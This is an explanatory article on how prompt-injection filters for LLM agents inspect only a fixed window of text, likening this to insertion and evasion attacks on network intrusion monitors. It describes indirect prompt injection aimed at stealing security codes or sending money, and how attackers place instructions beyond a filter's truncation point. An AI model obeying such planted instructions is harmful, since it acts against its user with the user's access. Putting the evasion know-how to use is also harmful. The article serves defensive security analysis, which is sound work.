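# Fixed inspection windows in the input filters that guard LLM agents, and how attackers exploit them

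## What an input filter does for an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task for a user by calling tools, such as an email search or a payment service, and reading what they return. Some of that text comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email, post a review or publish a web page, and the agent may treat a sentence in it as an order. Many developers therefore add an input filter, a separate program that screens text before the model reads it. The filter is usually a small classifier, and is also called a detector or guard model.

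The filter examines a limited amount of text for each verdict, called its inspection window. The protected model, which acts on whatever the filter lets through, can read hundreds of times as much and may receive the same content in another format. Text can therefore pass inspection and still steer the agent. Engineers who build network monitors have known about a version of this problem since the late 1990s.

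### One request, step by step

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, bank, travel agency and workplace chat in which agents attempt 97 everyday tasks. In one task, the user asks how many appointments there are on a certain day in May and wants the descriptions summarized. The model receives this request and a description of every available tool. It can't see the calendar, so it writes a function call with the name of the calendar tool and the date. Ordinary software runs the call, formats the day's events as text, and adds this text, called the tool output, to everything the model has read so far. The model then either calls another tool or answers. The calendar question takes one call, but the longest tasks in AgentDojo take up to eighteen.

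The developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and every tool output must together fit into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one; Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words.

Nothing in the context window forces the model to treat the user's words differently from the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues note that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If an outsider puts an instruction to the agent in the description of a calendar event, the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's question and may follow both. This attack, in which a third party plants instructions in content that an agent will read, is called indirect prompt injection. The damage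 can be considerable because the agent acts with the user's access. The attackers' goals in AgentDojo include obtaining a security code from the user's mail and sending as much money as possible to a stranger's account.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the filter screens every tool output before it enters the context window. If the filter flags an output, the deployment either drops that output or stops the task and asks a human. In the calendar example, the filter finds nothing, so the events go through unchanged and the user gets an answer without noticing the check.

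Dropping a flagged tool output can remove harmless content along with the suspicious part. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to injection, includes a comparison in which Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, checks each new tool output separately. The agent receives unflagged outputs unchanged, but in place of a flagged output it sees only a one-line notice of the omission. If an email tool returns twenty messages as one output and the filter flags it because of one message, the agent loses all twenty.

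Filters make attacks less likely to succeed. In the 2024 AgentDojo experiments, attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 percent of cases, and adding a detector lowered the rate to 8 percent. But these were generic attacks, not tailored to the detector. Liu likewise treats detection rates on public benchmarks as upper bounds, because an attacker who knows the filter would do better.

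Filtering is one of three families of defence that Liu distinguishes. Model-level defences train the protected model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, as in *RAISED*. System-level defences keep untrusted data away from the component that plans the agent's actions, so they do not depend on recognizing an injection. The filter's main advantage is convenience, since a developer can add one without changing the agent or the model. This matters because most developers rent their model through an interface and cannot retrain it, as Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Attack Atlas*.

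### From text to score to verdict

To build this kind of filter, developers train a classifier on texts they have labeled harmless or malicious. The classifier learns to give malicious texts high scores and harmless ones low scores, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and can then score texts outside its training data. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for example, scores a plain greeting at 0.001 and a blunt demand to ignore all previous instructions at 1.000. These are easy cases, and most of the difficulty is in scoring texts that fall between them.

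The filter gives each text x a score s(x) and flags the text if s(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold set by the developer. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of injected texts that it misses. Raising t never increases the false-positive rate and never reduces the false-negative rate, so moving the threshold can reduce one rate only by risking an increase in the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier.

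An invented example gives a feel for the proportions. An agent reads 10,020 tool outputs in a month, of which 10,000 are harmless and 20 carry an injection. The filter has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a false-negative rate of 30 percent:

- It flags 100 of the 10,000 harmless outputs.
- It flags 14 of the 20 injected outputs and misses 6.

Of the 114 alarms, 100 are false, even though both rates look respectable. If a person reviews every alarm, about seven out of eight reviews will find no injection. If the developer raises the threshold until only 10 harmless outputs a month set off an alarm, the filter might miss 12 injections instead of 6.

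Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer injections, and some classifiers lose far more than others. In Liu's tests, PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, caught 73 percent of the injected AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 20 percent of the harmless ones. With the threshold raised to hold false alarms to 1 percent, it caught only 2 percent of the injected outputs.

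This is why a single accuracy figure is little use for judging a filter. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates two ways of evaluating one. The first measures how well the filter scores malicious texts above harmless ones across all possible thresholds. The second measures its decisions to allow or block text under a limit on false positives. A detector can do acceptably on global measures and still block too much legitimate text to be usable. Liu therefore compares detectors by the share of injections they catch at a 1 percent false-positive rate, reasoning that a filter that screens everything will see far more harmless outputs than injected ones.

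### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm from a spam filter loses one message, but a false alarm can do more harm to an agent's task because each step may depend on the one before. Liu gives an example from AgentDojo's banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to update a password and pay a bill. The agent calls the password tool, which returns one short line confirming the update. PIGuard gives this line an injection score of 1.00, the highest possible. The deployment then drops the line or halts, and the user's task fails even though there was no attack.

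Liu therefore counts a task as blocked if the filter flags any one of its tool outputs, so even a low error rate can block many tasks. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with eighteen tool calls is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about one in six. Real errors are not independent, since a filter that wrongly flags one password confirmation will probably flag the next one too, but false alarms still add up in measured data. A small detector from the security company ProtectAI flagged 12 percent of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and would have stopped 34 percent of the tasks.

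Part of the problem is that most filters judge a tool output without access to the user's request. Only one of the fifteen detectors in Liu's evaluation could take the request as an input, and its documentation does not describe that use. Ordinary correspondence is full of instructions, such as a colleague's email asking the reader to forward an invoice, and a filter has to distinguish these from instructions aimed at the agent by their wording alone. That difficulty does not explain the password line, which contains no instruction.

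### Why the filter is so much smaller than the model

The agent cannot take its next step until the filter returns a verdict, so a task with eighteen tool calls includes eighteen waits. The filter checks every text, although nearly all are harmless, so almost every check uses time and computing power with no visible benefit to the developer. Rawat and colleagues list delay, throughput (how many texts the filter can check in a given time) and memory use among the things to weigh when choosing a filter. They suggest that models of around 100 million parameters can handle some attacks, while others need larger models. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

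The open detectors are roughly that size. Meta offers Prompt Guard 2 in two versions, labeled 22M and 86M for their millions of parameters, and recommends the smaller one to developers who have limited computing resources and need only English. Only one of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested has more than a billion parameters. Liu also tried two general-purpose models as judges, asking each whether a tool output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. These models have seven and eight billion parameters, which is modest for their type, but running one on every tool output already adds a noticeable amount of computation.

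Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's model for the most demanding work, at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, reading a 10,000-token web page costs 8 cents, and using a second copy of the model as a filter would add another 8 cents. Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's smallest current model, which it recommends for high-volume jobs such as classification, starts at $0.10 per million, or a tenth of a cent for the page. Haiku 5.5 has the same context window as Anthropic's larger models, so price alone no longer forces developers to accept a filter with a short window, but the detectors they can download and run themselves still have short windows.

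The filters' windows are short compared with those of the models they might protect. Google's *Long context* describes a window of one million tokens as standard for its Gemini models, and Anthropic gives the same figure for all four of its latest models. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for its most capable model. Part of such a window is for the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of one model with a window of that size, lists an input limit of 922,000 tokens. The word counts below are approximate because they use Google's rule of thumb, and other companies' models split text into tokens somewhat differently.

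| Program | Most tokens at once | Roughly, in English words |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of the fifteen detectors, including Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard | 512 | 300–400 |
| One detector (Sheltron) | 1,024 | 600–800 |
| Four detectors released in 2025 and 2026 | 2,048 | 1,200–1,600 |
| Latest Claude models; Gemini | 1,000,000 | 600,000–800,000 |
| OpenAI's most capable model | 1,050,000 | 630,000–840,000 |

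The model's window is about 500 to 2,000 times as long as the filter's. This ratio somewhat overstates the practical gap, because the filter examines one tool output at a time while the context window holds the whole task. But a single output can easily exceed 400 words, as contracts and most news articles do. Even in AgentDojo, whose records are synthetic and tidy, the data for one task could reach 7,000 tokens in 2024, nearly fourteen times what Prompt Guard 2 examines in one pass.

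Rawat and colleagues advised in 2024 that a filter in front of a model should handle inputs of any length, or at least match the model's context length, because many attacks are long. None of the fifteen detectors can process nearly that much text in a single pass. To screen a long tool output with one of them, a developer has to truncate the text or have the detector score it in pieces.

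## What network intrusion detection learned about inspecting traffic for someone else

By the late 1990s several companies were selling network intrusion detection systems, programs that watch an organization's network for signs of attack. Such a monitor usually runs on its own machine and copies packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, as they travel to and from the hosts, the computers the organization wants to protect. It works without any input from the hosts and doesn't slow the network down. Most products recognized attacks by signature, searching the traffic for text known to occur in a particular attack, such as the name of a web server script with a security hole.

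In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that this design was fundamentally flawed. Vern Paxson, who was building his own monitor, described several of the same attacks at about the same time.

### Why the traffic doesn't settle what the host received

A packet matters because of what the receiving host does after processing it. A network intrusion monitor therefore has to predict, from the packets alone, how that host will behave.

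The packets don't contain enough information for a monitor to determine which ones the host will receive and accept. Most hosts discard a damaged packet, but some check less carefully than others. A host that has run out of memory discards packets it would otherwise accept. The monitor may also sit at a different point on the network, so a packet can pass it and never reach the host, or reach the host after conditions there have changed. If a packet is lost between the two ends of a connection, the sender transmits the data again when it receives no acknowledgement. A monitor that misses a packet has no practical way to request another copy.

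So the monitor's version of a message can differ from the host's. Attackers can exploit this because they write the traffic and can choose exactly the kind that the two machines interpret differently.

Some of these disagreements were ordinary bugs. A monitor that never checked packets for damage, for instance, could be fixed by adding the check. The harder cases were those that Ptacek and Newsham called ambiguous, where drawing an important conclusion about a packet required a second source of information. They listed nine, of which two depended on the layout of the network and seven on the host's operating system or settings. Better programming alone can't remove such an ambiguity, because the missing information isn't in the traffic.

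### Insertion and evasion

Ptacek and Newsham gave names to the two ways in which a monitor can misjudge a packet:

- **Insertion:** the monitor accepts a packet that the host rejects. The attacker has inserted data into the monitor's version of the message.
- **Evasion:** the monitor rejects a packet that the host accepts. The data in it has evaded inspection.

Both can happen in a single short message. Networks routinely split data into pieces, number the pieces by position and leave the receiver to put them back together. Pieces can overlap, usually because the sender has transmitted something twice. Suppose that a monitor searches for the word DELETE, and that three pieces arrive in this order:

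| Arrival | Positions in the message | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1–3 | DEL |
| Second | 4–6 | UXE |
| Third | 4–6 | ETE |

The second and third pieces cover the same positions with different letters. A machine reads DELUXE if it keeps the older data and DELETE if it keeps the newer. Suppose the monitor keeps the older data and the host keeps the newer. The monitor then accepts UXE, which the host discards (an insertion), and rejects ETE, which the host uses (an evasion). The host reads DELETE, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the rules are swapped, the monitor raises an alarm about a word that the host never reads.

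Operating systems did differ in this way. In 1998, Windows NT always kept the older data, while several Unix systems preferred the newer data in some kinds of overlap. A monitor that applied one rule to every host would be wrong about some of them.

A monitor has to be exactly as strict as the host it protects, and in the same places. Insertion happens when the monitor is less strict than the host. Making the monitor discard anything dubious reduces insertion, but a monitor that is stricter than the host is open to evasion, which Ptacek and Newsham considered easier to exploit and more damaging. A network may contain hundreds of hosts that differ from one another, and the monitor has to match each of them.

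### Fail-open

The third class of attack, denial of service, disables the monitor rather than making it less accurate. An attacker can crash it through a bug or use up its memory, processing time or disk space. Monitors are unusually exposed to exhaustion because they have to follow all of the hosts' conversations at once, while each host handles only its own traffic.

When a device fails, the effect depends on where it sits. A firewall stands in the path of the traffic and decides what may pass. Good firewalls are fail-closed, meaning that if one crashes, nothing gets through and the network is cut off but still protected. A passive monitor only receives copies of the traffic. This made monitors pleasant to install, because they never got in the way, but it also meant that when one stopped, traffic kept flowing and an attacker could proceed as if the monitor weren't there. Ptacek and Newsham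 therefore called passive monitoring inherently fail-open.

Some products could also respond to an attack by instructing a router to block its apparent source. Ptacek and Newsham thought this might do more harm than good, because attackers can forge the sender's address on a packet. A forged attack that seemed to come from an essential server would make the monitor cut the network off from that server. They advised operators not to let their systems react to arbitrary attacks.

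### Four products tested

To test the argument, Ptacek and Newsham took four of the most popular systems on the market: RealSecure from Internet Security Systems, NetRanger from WheelGroup, SessionWall-3 from AbirNet, and NFR from Network Flight Recorder, a programmable monitoring engine that customers could turn into an intrusion detection system. They chose an attack on web servers that all four recognized in its plain form, then sent it in different forms to a real target computer, which served as a control. The monitor should have reported the attack only when the target reconstructed it, and not when the target discarded it.

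The suite had 27 tests, including two baselines. NetRanger required expensive hardware, so the researchers tested it over the internet with help from an organization that owned a NetRanger system, and they did not run seven of the tests.

None of the four systems detected the attack when it arrived in fragmented packets, although fragmentation is normal on the internet. NFR could reassemble fragments, but its signature search failed on fragmented traffic. RealSecure seemed to have two separate components for reading traffic, one that searched for signatures and one that replayed sessions for administrators, and the two handled the same traffic differently.

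The results also show the trade-off between insertion and evasion. Three tests checked whether the monitor would accept data that the host rejects, and one checked whether it would miss data that the host accepts:

| Product | Insertion tests failed | Evasion test |
|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 3 of 3 | Passed |
| NFR | 3 of 3 | Passed |
| NetRanger | 1 of 2 performed | Failed |
| SessionWall-3 | 0 of 3 | Failed |

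The two most permissive monitors passed the evasion test and the strictest one failed it, which is consistent with the argument. But four tests are too few to establish a pattern, and Ptacek and Newsham warned against using their results to rank the products, since one bug could make a product fail a whole group of tests.

In "Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service: Eluding Network Intrusion Detection", Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely elude every system they examined. Their tests support this for insertion and evasion. But all 27 tests concern how a monitor reconstructs traffic, so the case for denial of service rests on reasoning about the design.

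### What still worked in 2012 and 2025

Fourteen years later, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Techniques*, surveyed the field and tested three newer systems: the open-source monitor Snort and two commercial products, FortiGate and a ZyXEL system, whose individual results they anonymized. These were intrusion prevention systems, which sit in the path of traffic and can block it. All three blocked the test attack when it was undisguised.

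The developers had learned from the 1998 findings. All three systems still caught the attack under eighteen of twenty manipulations of the network traffic, including conflicting duplicates of the DELUXE kind. Snort tracked each connection so that it could ignore invalid packets, and the commercial products rewrote traffic so that it could be read only one way. The other two manipulations succeeded because the systems failed to reassemble data that had been split into small pieces.

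Because Snort's code is public, Cheng and colleagues could find out why. Snort joined the small pieces but passed the result to its search routine in stretches of limited length. The signature had four parts, and the stretch ended before the last two, so the search routine reported no match even though the host would receive all four. The researchers had set Snort's reassembly buffers to unlimited size, so a lack of buffer space did not cause the failure.

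Disguises also worked when they changed only the text inside the packets. In what Cheng and colleagues call payload mutation, the attacker rewrites a request so that it looks different but means the same to the receiving program. Both commercial products handled nine such rewritings of web requests, while Snort no longer raised many of its alerts. With SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in the input to a website, all three systems missed four disguises out of five. To undo a disguise, a monitor has to interpret the text the way the program on the host will, and programs differ. For example, one common web server treats a backslash as a slash and another does not.

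Attackers can disguise malicious program code in a similar way, by encrypting it or replacing instructions with equivalent ones. This got past Snort and one of the commercial products. Cheng and colleagues also tried a tool that runs suspicious code in a simulated processor instead of comparing it with known patterns. It detected 24 of 28 disguised samples. Imitating what the host would do clearly helped, though it takes more computation than a pattern search.

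By 2012, then, the original overlap trick looked largely solved. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, returned to it and found that the solution had aged. They tested nine kinds of overlap against four families of operating systems, which gives 36 combinations for each protocol, and compared the hosts' readings with those of three widely used monitors:

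| Monitor | IPv4 mismatches | IPv6 mismatches | TCP mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 11% | 17% | 3% |
| Suricata | 22% | 25% | 3% |
| Zeek | 25% | 78% | 31% |

IPv4 and IPv6 are the two versions of the protocol that carries packets across the internet, and TCP assembles their contents into a continuous stream. Snort and Suricata handle overlapping data better than Zeek because an operator can specify which operating system each host runs, while Zeek applies the same rule to every host. But the rules built into Snort and Suricata are based on studies from 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they treat overlaps in IPv4.

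A mismatch doesn't always help an attacker. None of Snort's mismatches in IPv4 or IPv6 would have let an attack reach the tested hosts unseen; they could only make Snort read something that the host did not. So a monitor that imitates its hosts can come close to matching them, provided that someone keeps checking that it does.

In *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), Aubard, Mazel and colleagues extended tests from two overlapping pieces of data to three and found 15 different behaviours among 23 implementations. Knowing how a system handles every possible pair was enough to predict how it would handle three pieces in only 25 of 61 cases. Existing monitors still apply rules for pairs to longer sequences.

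### Two parsers and one language

Researchers in language-theoretic security have generalized the 1998 result. They treat the inputs that a program accepts as a formal language, a set of strings that a grammar defines. The code that reads the input is a parser, which decides whether a string belongs to the language and works out its structure. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that when parts of a system exchange messages, security depends on their parsers performing equivalent computations on those messages.

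In notation adapted from theirs, let *H*(*x*) be the content that the host derives from an input *x*, and *M*(*x*) the content that the monitor derives from it. The monitor bases its verdict on *M*(*x*), but any harm depends on *H*(*x*). If *M*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every *x*, the monitor always judges the same content that the host derives, though its verdict may still be wrong. If they differ for any *x*, an attacker who finds that input can get the monitor to approve content other than what the host receives. In the earlier example, *x* is the set of three pieces, *M*(*x*) is DELUXE and *H*(*x*) is DELETE.

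The problem also occurs outside network monitors, for example in the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate is a file that a certificate authority signs after checking who owns the site's name. Sassaman and colleagues describe certificates in which the authority read one name and the visitor's browser read another. The browser stopped reading at a character it took to mark the end of the name, so the authority had in effect vouched for a site that the applicant did not own.

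Ali and Smith analyse 18 cases of this kind in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*. In one, Android used one parser to verify an app's installation file and another to extract its contents. The two interpreted a length field differently, so an attacker could give the verifier harmless data while the phone extracted something malicious. Each parser may look free of bugs on its own, since the fault lies in the combination. Ali and Smith also note that two parsers can both comply with an ambiguous standard and still disagree.

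A general procedure can determine whether two parsers agree if the language they read is regular or deterministic context-free. A program can read such a language from start to finish without guessing, using at most a stack as memory. For more complex languages the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every pair of grammars. Sassaman and colleagues point out that a format is more complex than deterministic context-free as soon as one element determines the structure of another, as when a number at the start gives the length of the field that follows. Most network protocols contain such length fields.

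This theorem rules out a procedure that works for all pairs, but a particular pair may still be provably equivalent, most simply when both programs run the same code. The theorem also concerns only whether two grammars accept the same set of strings, which isn't enough for security. Both machines in the DELETE example accept all three pieces but end up with different words.

Sassaman and colleagues do not consider intrusion detection a viable solution, though it may help against known attacks at first. A monitor has to reproduce the same processing that makes the host vulnerable, so adding one replaces the hard problem of validating input with the hard problem of ensuring that the monitor and host process it equivalently. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues add that a monitor that doesn't match its target can make matters worse by creating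 a false expectation of security. They propose designing simpler input languages, so that the parsers can be less powerful and their agreement easier to check.

The test results support a milder view. The 2012 systems caught most of the network-level manipulations that Cheng and colleagues tried, so monitoring is still useful. But the theory shows that a monitor can't guarantee it will catch every attack, so an operator can't infer from a lack of alerts that nothing harmful arrived.

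### How far the comparison with LLM filters holds

An input filter for an LLM agent is in the monitor's position because it judges text that a different program will act on. Here *M* is the filter's reading and *H* is the protected model's. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes how an instruction can remain legible in the full prompt while a guard model that inspects limited windows never sees enough of it at once to flag it. In the 1998 terminology this is evasion, since the model accepts text that the filter left out or couldn't assess as a whole.

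In some respects, an LLM filter has an easier job than a network monitor. A monitor may have to imitate hundreds of machines that their owners keep replacing and updating, and packets can go missing between it and those machines. An LLM filter typically protects one model, and the developer knows which. The software connecting them holds the complete text of each tool output and can give the filter and the model the same characters. A developer can therefore use much of the information that Ptacek and Newsham found missing from network traffic.

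A monitor must first reconstruct the message that arrived, so that it has the same characters as the receiving program, and then judge what the message would do, which is harder. Network protocols have written specifications that cover much of the first job. For a filter that reads English, the second job is most of the work, and no specification states what a language model will do on reading a given sentence. Sassaman and colleagues contrast people with formally specified programs in a similar way. When a person responds unexpectedly, it is difficult to tell whether they misunderstood the message or the sender expected the wrong thing. When a program's behaviour is formally specified, a researcher can work out which response is correct.

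An experiment with prompt injection shows the value of a precise specification. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15,000 attempts to make a model reveal secrets. A filter that compared each of the model's responses with a list of the known secret values let none through. Every other defence eventually failed. Filters that looked for malicious wording in the input failed because an attack can be phrased in effectively unlimited ways. The output filter only had to check whether a given string occurred in the response, which can be determined exactly. This method doesn't work for most of what an agent does, since no list of strings separates a payment that the user wanted from one that a stranger requested.

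Specifications gave network engineers only limited protection. The standards for IPv4 and TCP neither forbid overlapping data nor specify how to handle it. The IPv6 standard has banned overlaps since 2017, yet Aubard and colleagues found current versions of Windows and Linux that still reassemble some of them. But a specification does establish who is at fault. When Aubard and colleagues reported two reassembly errors in the operating system OpenBSD, its developers fixed them. If a filter and a model interpret an ambiguous email differently, neither has violated a standard.

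Network monitors also have an advantage because many evasions look strange. Overlapping pieces are uncommon in ordinary traffic, and Ptacek and Newsham considered a connection consisting entirely of them almost certainly an attack. A monitor can flag such traffic without determining its content. A filter with a short window has no equally convenient sign of an attack, because many ordinary documents also exceed the window.

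The comparison is also weaker because a filter can sit between the agent and incoming content and withhold whatever it flags, as in the experiments of *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. A passive monitor cannot do this. A developer can therefore make the filter fail closed, so that the software withholds the text if the guard model crashes or times out.

However, a system that can block traffic will still let through an attack that it misreads. The three systems that Cheng and colleagues tested could all block traffic, but they missed the disguised attacks. A filter in the agent's path can also be fail-open while it is working normally, although Ptacek and Newsham used the term for a device that had been disabled. If an LLM filter scores only the first part of a document and releases all of it, the rest gets through unchecked, and neither the developer nor the user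 gets any sign that part of the document went unread.

A fail-closed filter discards the harmless part of a flagged tool output along with the rest, so an outsider can deprive the agent of legitimate information by sending something that the filter will flag. Operators of reactive monitors would have recognized this weakness.

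## Truncation: the part of the input that is never inspected

The simplest way to classify a text longer than a filter's inspection window is to truncate it. The software keeps as much as fits, the classifier scores that part, and the deployment applies the verdict to the whole text. Even if that score is correct for the kept part, it contains no information about the rest.

The inspection window can be shorter than the filter's own input limit. The two general-purpose models Liu tried as judges can handle long prompts, but the test cut every tool output to 6,000 characters, or about 1,500 tokens, before passing it to them. If a developer replaces a small classifier with a large model but the code still truncates the input this way, everything past the cutoff remains uninspected.

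### Coverage

Coverage is the share of an input that the filter examines. If the window holds *w* tokens and the input has *n*, truncation gives a coverage of *w*/*n*, or 1 if the whole input fits. A 12,000-token document has roughly 7,000 to 10,000 English words, about the length of a detailed contract. A 512-token window covers about 4 percent of it. A 2,048-token window, the longest among the open detectors in Liu's evaluation, covers 17 percent.

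A detector's window limits how many injections it can catch, however accurate it is. Wolf Defender, a 2026 detector with a 2,048-token window, caught 74 percent of the injected AgentDojo outputs when Liu held false alarms to 1 percent. Its window covers about 17 percent of the 12,000-token document. If a short injection is equally likely to be anywhere in that document, and Wolf Defender catches 74 percent of those inside its window, it catches 0.17 × 0.74, or about 13 percent, overall. A perfect classifier with the same window would catch 17 percent.

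Tests can miss this problem because many test texts are short. Liu measured false alarms on pieces of ordinary prose of 80 to 220 words, which fit into even the shortest window. An error rate measured on such pieces shows how accurate the classifier is on text that fits in its window. A developer has to work out separately how much of the agent's real input the classifier will inspect.

### What to keep and what to do with the rest

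Liu truncated long inputs for eleven of the fifteen detectors. The other four, Sheltron and three versions of Prompt Guard, come with instructions to score a long text in pieces, which inspects more of the input but causes other problems.

Truncation usually keeps the start of a text. That suits a news article, which tends to put the main facts at the top, but not a log file with the newest entries at the bottom. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit of filters, also has settings that keep both ends and drop the middle. All of these choices leave the same amount of text unread, but in different places.

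The filter's own formatting can also use up part of the window. Prismor, one of the detectors Liu tested, is a small language model that takes its input as a chat ending with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Its documented procedure truncates the whole chat to 512 tokens, which removes the marker when the input is long. Liu kept the format intact by truncating only the text under inspection.

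A classifier's score doesn't show whether the input was truncated. It could return 0.02 after reading all of a document or only 4 percent of it. To report truncation, the filter has to return something besides the score, such as a count of the tokens it read or a separate result for texts it could not finish.

Finally, the deployment has to handle text that is too long for the filter. It can block the text, pass all of it after checking only part, or pass only the part that the filter checked. The second option makes the filter fail-open for the unchecked part. With the third, the filter has checked everything the model reads, but the agent has to work from an incomplete document.

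### Why a fixed rule helps an outsider

If a filter always cuts its input at the same place, an attacker who knows the rule and writes the whole document can tell which part the filter will not read. This requires no access to the filter and no skill at deceiving classifiers, because the classifier never scores that part. Knowing the rule is less useful to an attacker who controls only one record in a long tool output, because the tool determines where the record appears, though it may still fall outside the window by chance.

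An open detector's truncation rule is hard to keep secret because its files and documentation give the length of the window. Meta's description of the original Prompt Guard, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), warns that attackers can use the published model to construct inputs that mislead it. A company that runs its filter as a service could hide more, but its customers need to know the limit to tell which documents were only partly inspected. Because the rule is fixed, a single leak would also expose every deployment that uses it.

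A developer could instead vary which part of each document the filter reads, for example by choosing it at random. An outsider could then no longer be sure that a passage would go unread. But if the filter reads 4 percent of a document, the chance of being read, averaged over all positions, is 4 percent, so some positions must have a chance of 4 percent or less, however the part is chosen. An attacker who knows how the choice works can put a passage in one of those positions, and the filter will miss it at least 96 percent of the time.

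Variation is more useful against an attacker who sends many documents. If the classifier is perfect and each independently chosen window covers 4 percent of a document, the filter has about an even chance of catching at least one injection in seventeen documents. The operator would then know that an attack was under way, but by that point about sixteen of the seventeen would have reached the agent. Variation also makes harmless documents harder to deal with, because the same file might set off an alarm one day and pass the next.

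Meta justifies using a small filter by arguing that less motivated attackers fall back on common phrases that are easy to detect. This is reasonable for text the filter inspects, but truncation lets through even an obvious injection if it is in the uninspected part. A short window therefore also weakens the filter against the attackers it handles best.

### What the vendors document

Liu did not evaluate commercial services because they are closed, so the vendors' documentation is the main evidence for them. The limits below come from Meta, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, Google Cloud and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*. The coverage figures assume four characters per token.

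| Filter | Limit that applies to injection checks | Coverage of a 12,000-token document in one check | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | 4% | Meta recommends splitting it and scanning every segment |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the prompt; 10,000 in total for up to five documents | 21% | The list of limits does not cover this |
| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens | 100% | Returns a match if it finds one, otherwise reports that it skipped detection |
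| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A quota of text per second | Depends on the quota | AWS denies requests that exceed the quota |

An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for injection detection and said that the service would be less accurate on longer text but would not return an error. An application could therefore receive the same clean result for a document that the filter had not properly checked as for one that it had.

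According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google raised the limit to 10,000 tokens in July 2025 and introduced a separate result for longer texts in which the filter had found nothing. In August 2026 it raised the limit again, to 65,536 tokens, or some 40,000 to 50,000 words. The window had grown about thirty-three-fold in fifteen months. It is still only about 7 percent of a million-token context window, but few emails or web pages exceed the new limit.

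The separate result helps only if the application handles it correctly. A program that looks for "match found" and passes everything else will treat a skipped check as a clean one. It may even discard a detection, because Model Armor can report a check as skipped after a filter has found a match. Developers can give the service a list of phrases to ignore, to reduce false alarms, but it compares only the first part of a very long input with this list. If a filter finds a match in such an input and the comparison gives no reason to ignore it, Model Armor reports the check as skipped. It is therefore safer to treat text with a skipped check as possibly harmful.

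Model Armor's limits also differ from one check to another. It searches about 130,000 tokens of English text for sensitive data, such as credit card numbers, which is twice as much as it searches for injections. It checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text for known malicious sites, and it skips files larger than 4 megabytes. A report that Model Armor "scanned" a document therefore means little unless it lists which checks ran and how much of the document each one covered.

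Microsoft's limit is much lower and has not changed in the same way. *Prompt Shields*, written when the service officially supported only English, already gave the limit as 10,000 characters. According to TrueFoundry, which provides a gateway between applications and AI services, a longer request fails unless the developer splits it. A failed request is safer than silent truncation because the application isn't told that the input is clean, but it still has to decide what to do with the document.

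Spotlighting, another Microsoft defence, which is offered as a preview, can make the length problem worse. It re-encodes outside documents in base-64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. Base-64 uses four characters for every three bytes of the original, and Microsoft warns that this can push large documents over input size limits.

Amazon instead limits the rate at which an account sends text, measured in units of about 1,000 characters. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024), a reprint of a post by an AWS specialist, gives a default of 25 units per second and advises developers to send anything longer in pieces, one after another. The 12,000-token document would be about 48 units, nearly twice that limit.

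AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports that Amazon raised some of these quotas in 2025, and they now vary by region and type of check. The check for topics a developer has forbidden can process 200 units per second in two American regions and 25 in every other region. All of an account's traffic in a region counts towards the quota, so a document that is usually checked without trouble may be refused when traffic is heavy. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* lists this refusal as an error, so here too the application gets no verdict that it could mistake for a clean one.

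Amazon's service is the only one of the four with a documented direct measure of coverage. Each response includes two numbers, which AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines as the number of characters the guardrail covered and the total number of characters. If a response reported 2,000 characters covered out of 48,000, the developer would know that the guardrail had examined about 4 percent of the text, but not which part. A program could refuse any text for which the two numbers differ.

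### Who decides when the filter can't finish

In most of these products the filter only gives a verdict, and other software acts on it. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, an operator can choose a mode that only logs violations or one that blocks them, but even in blocking mode the service that called Model Armor has to do the blocking. Microsoft offers a similar choice between annotating suspicious text and blocking it.

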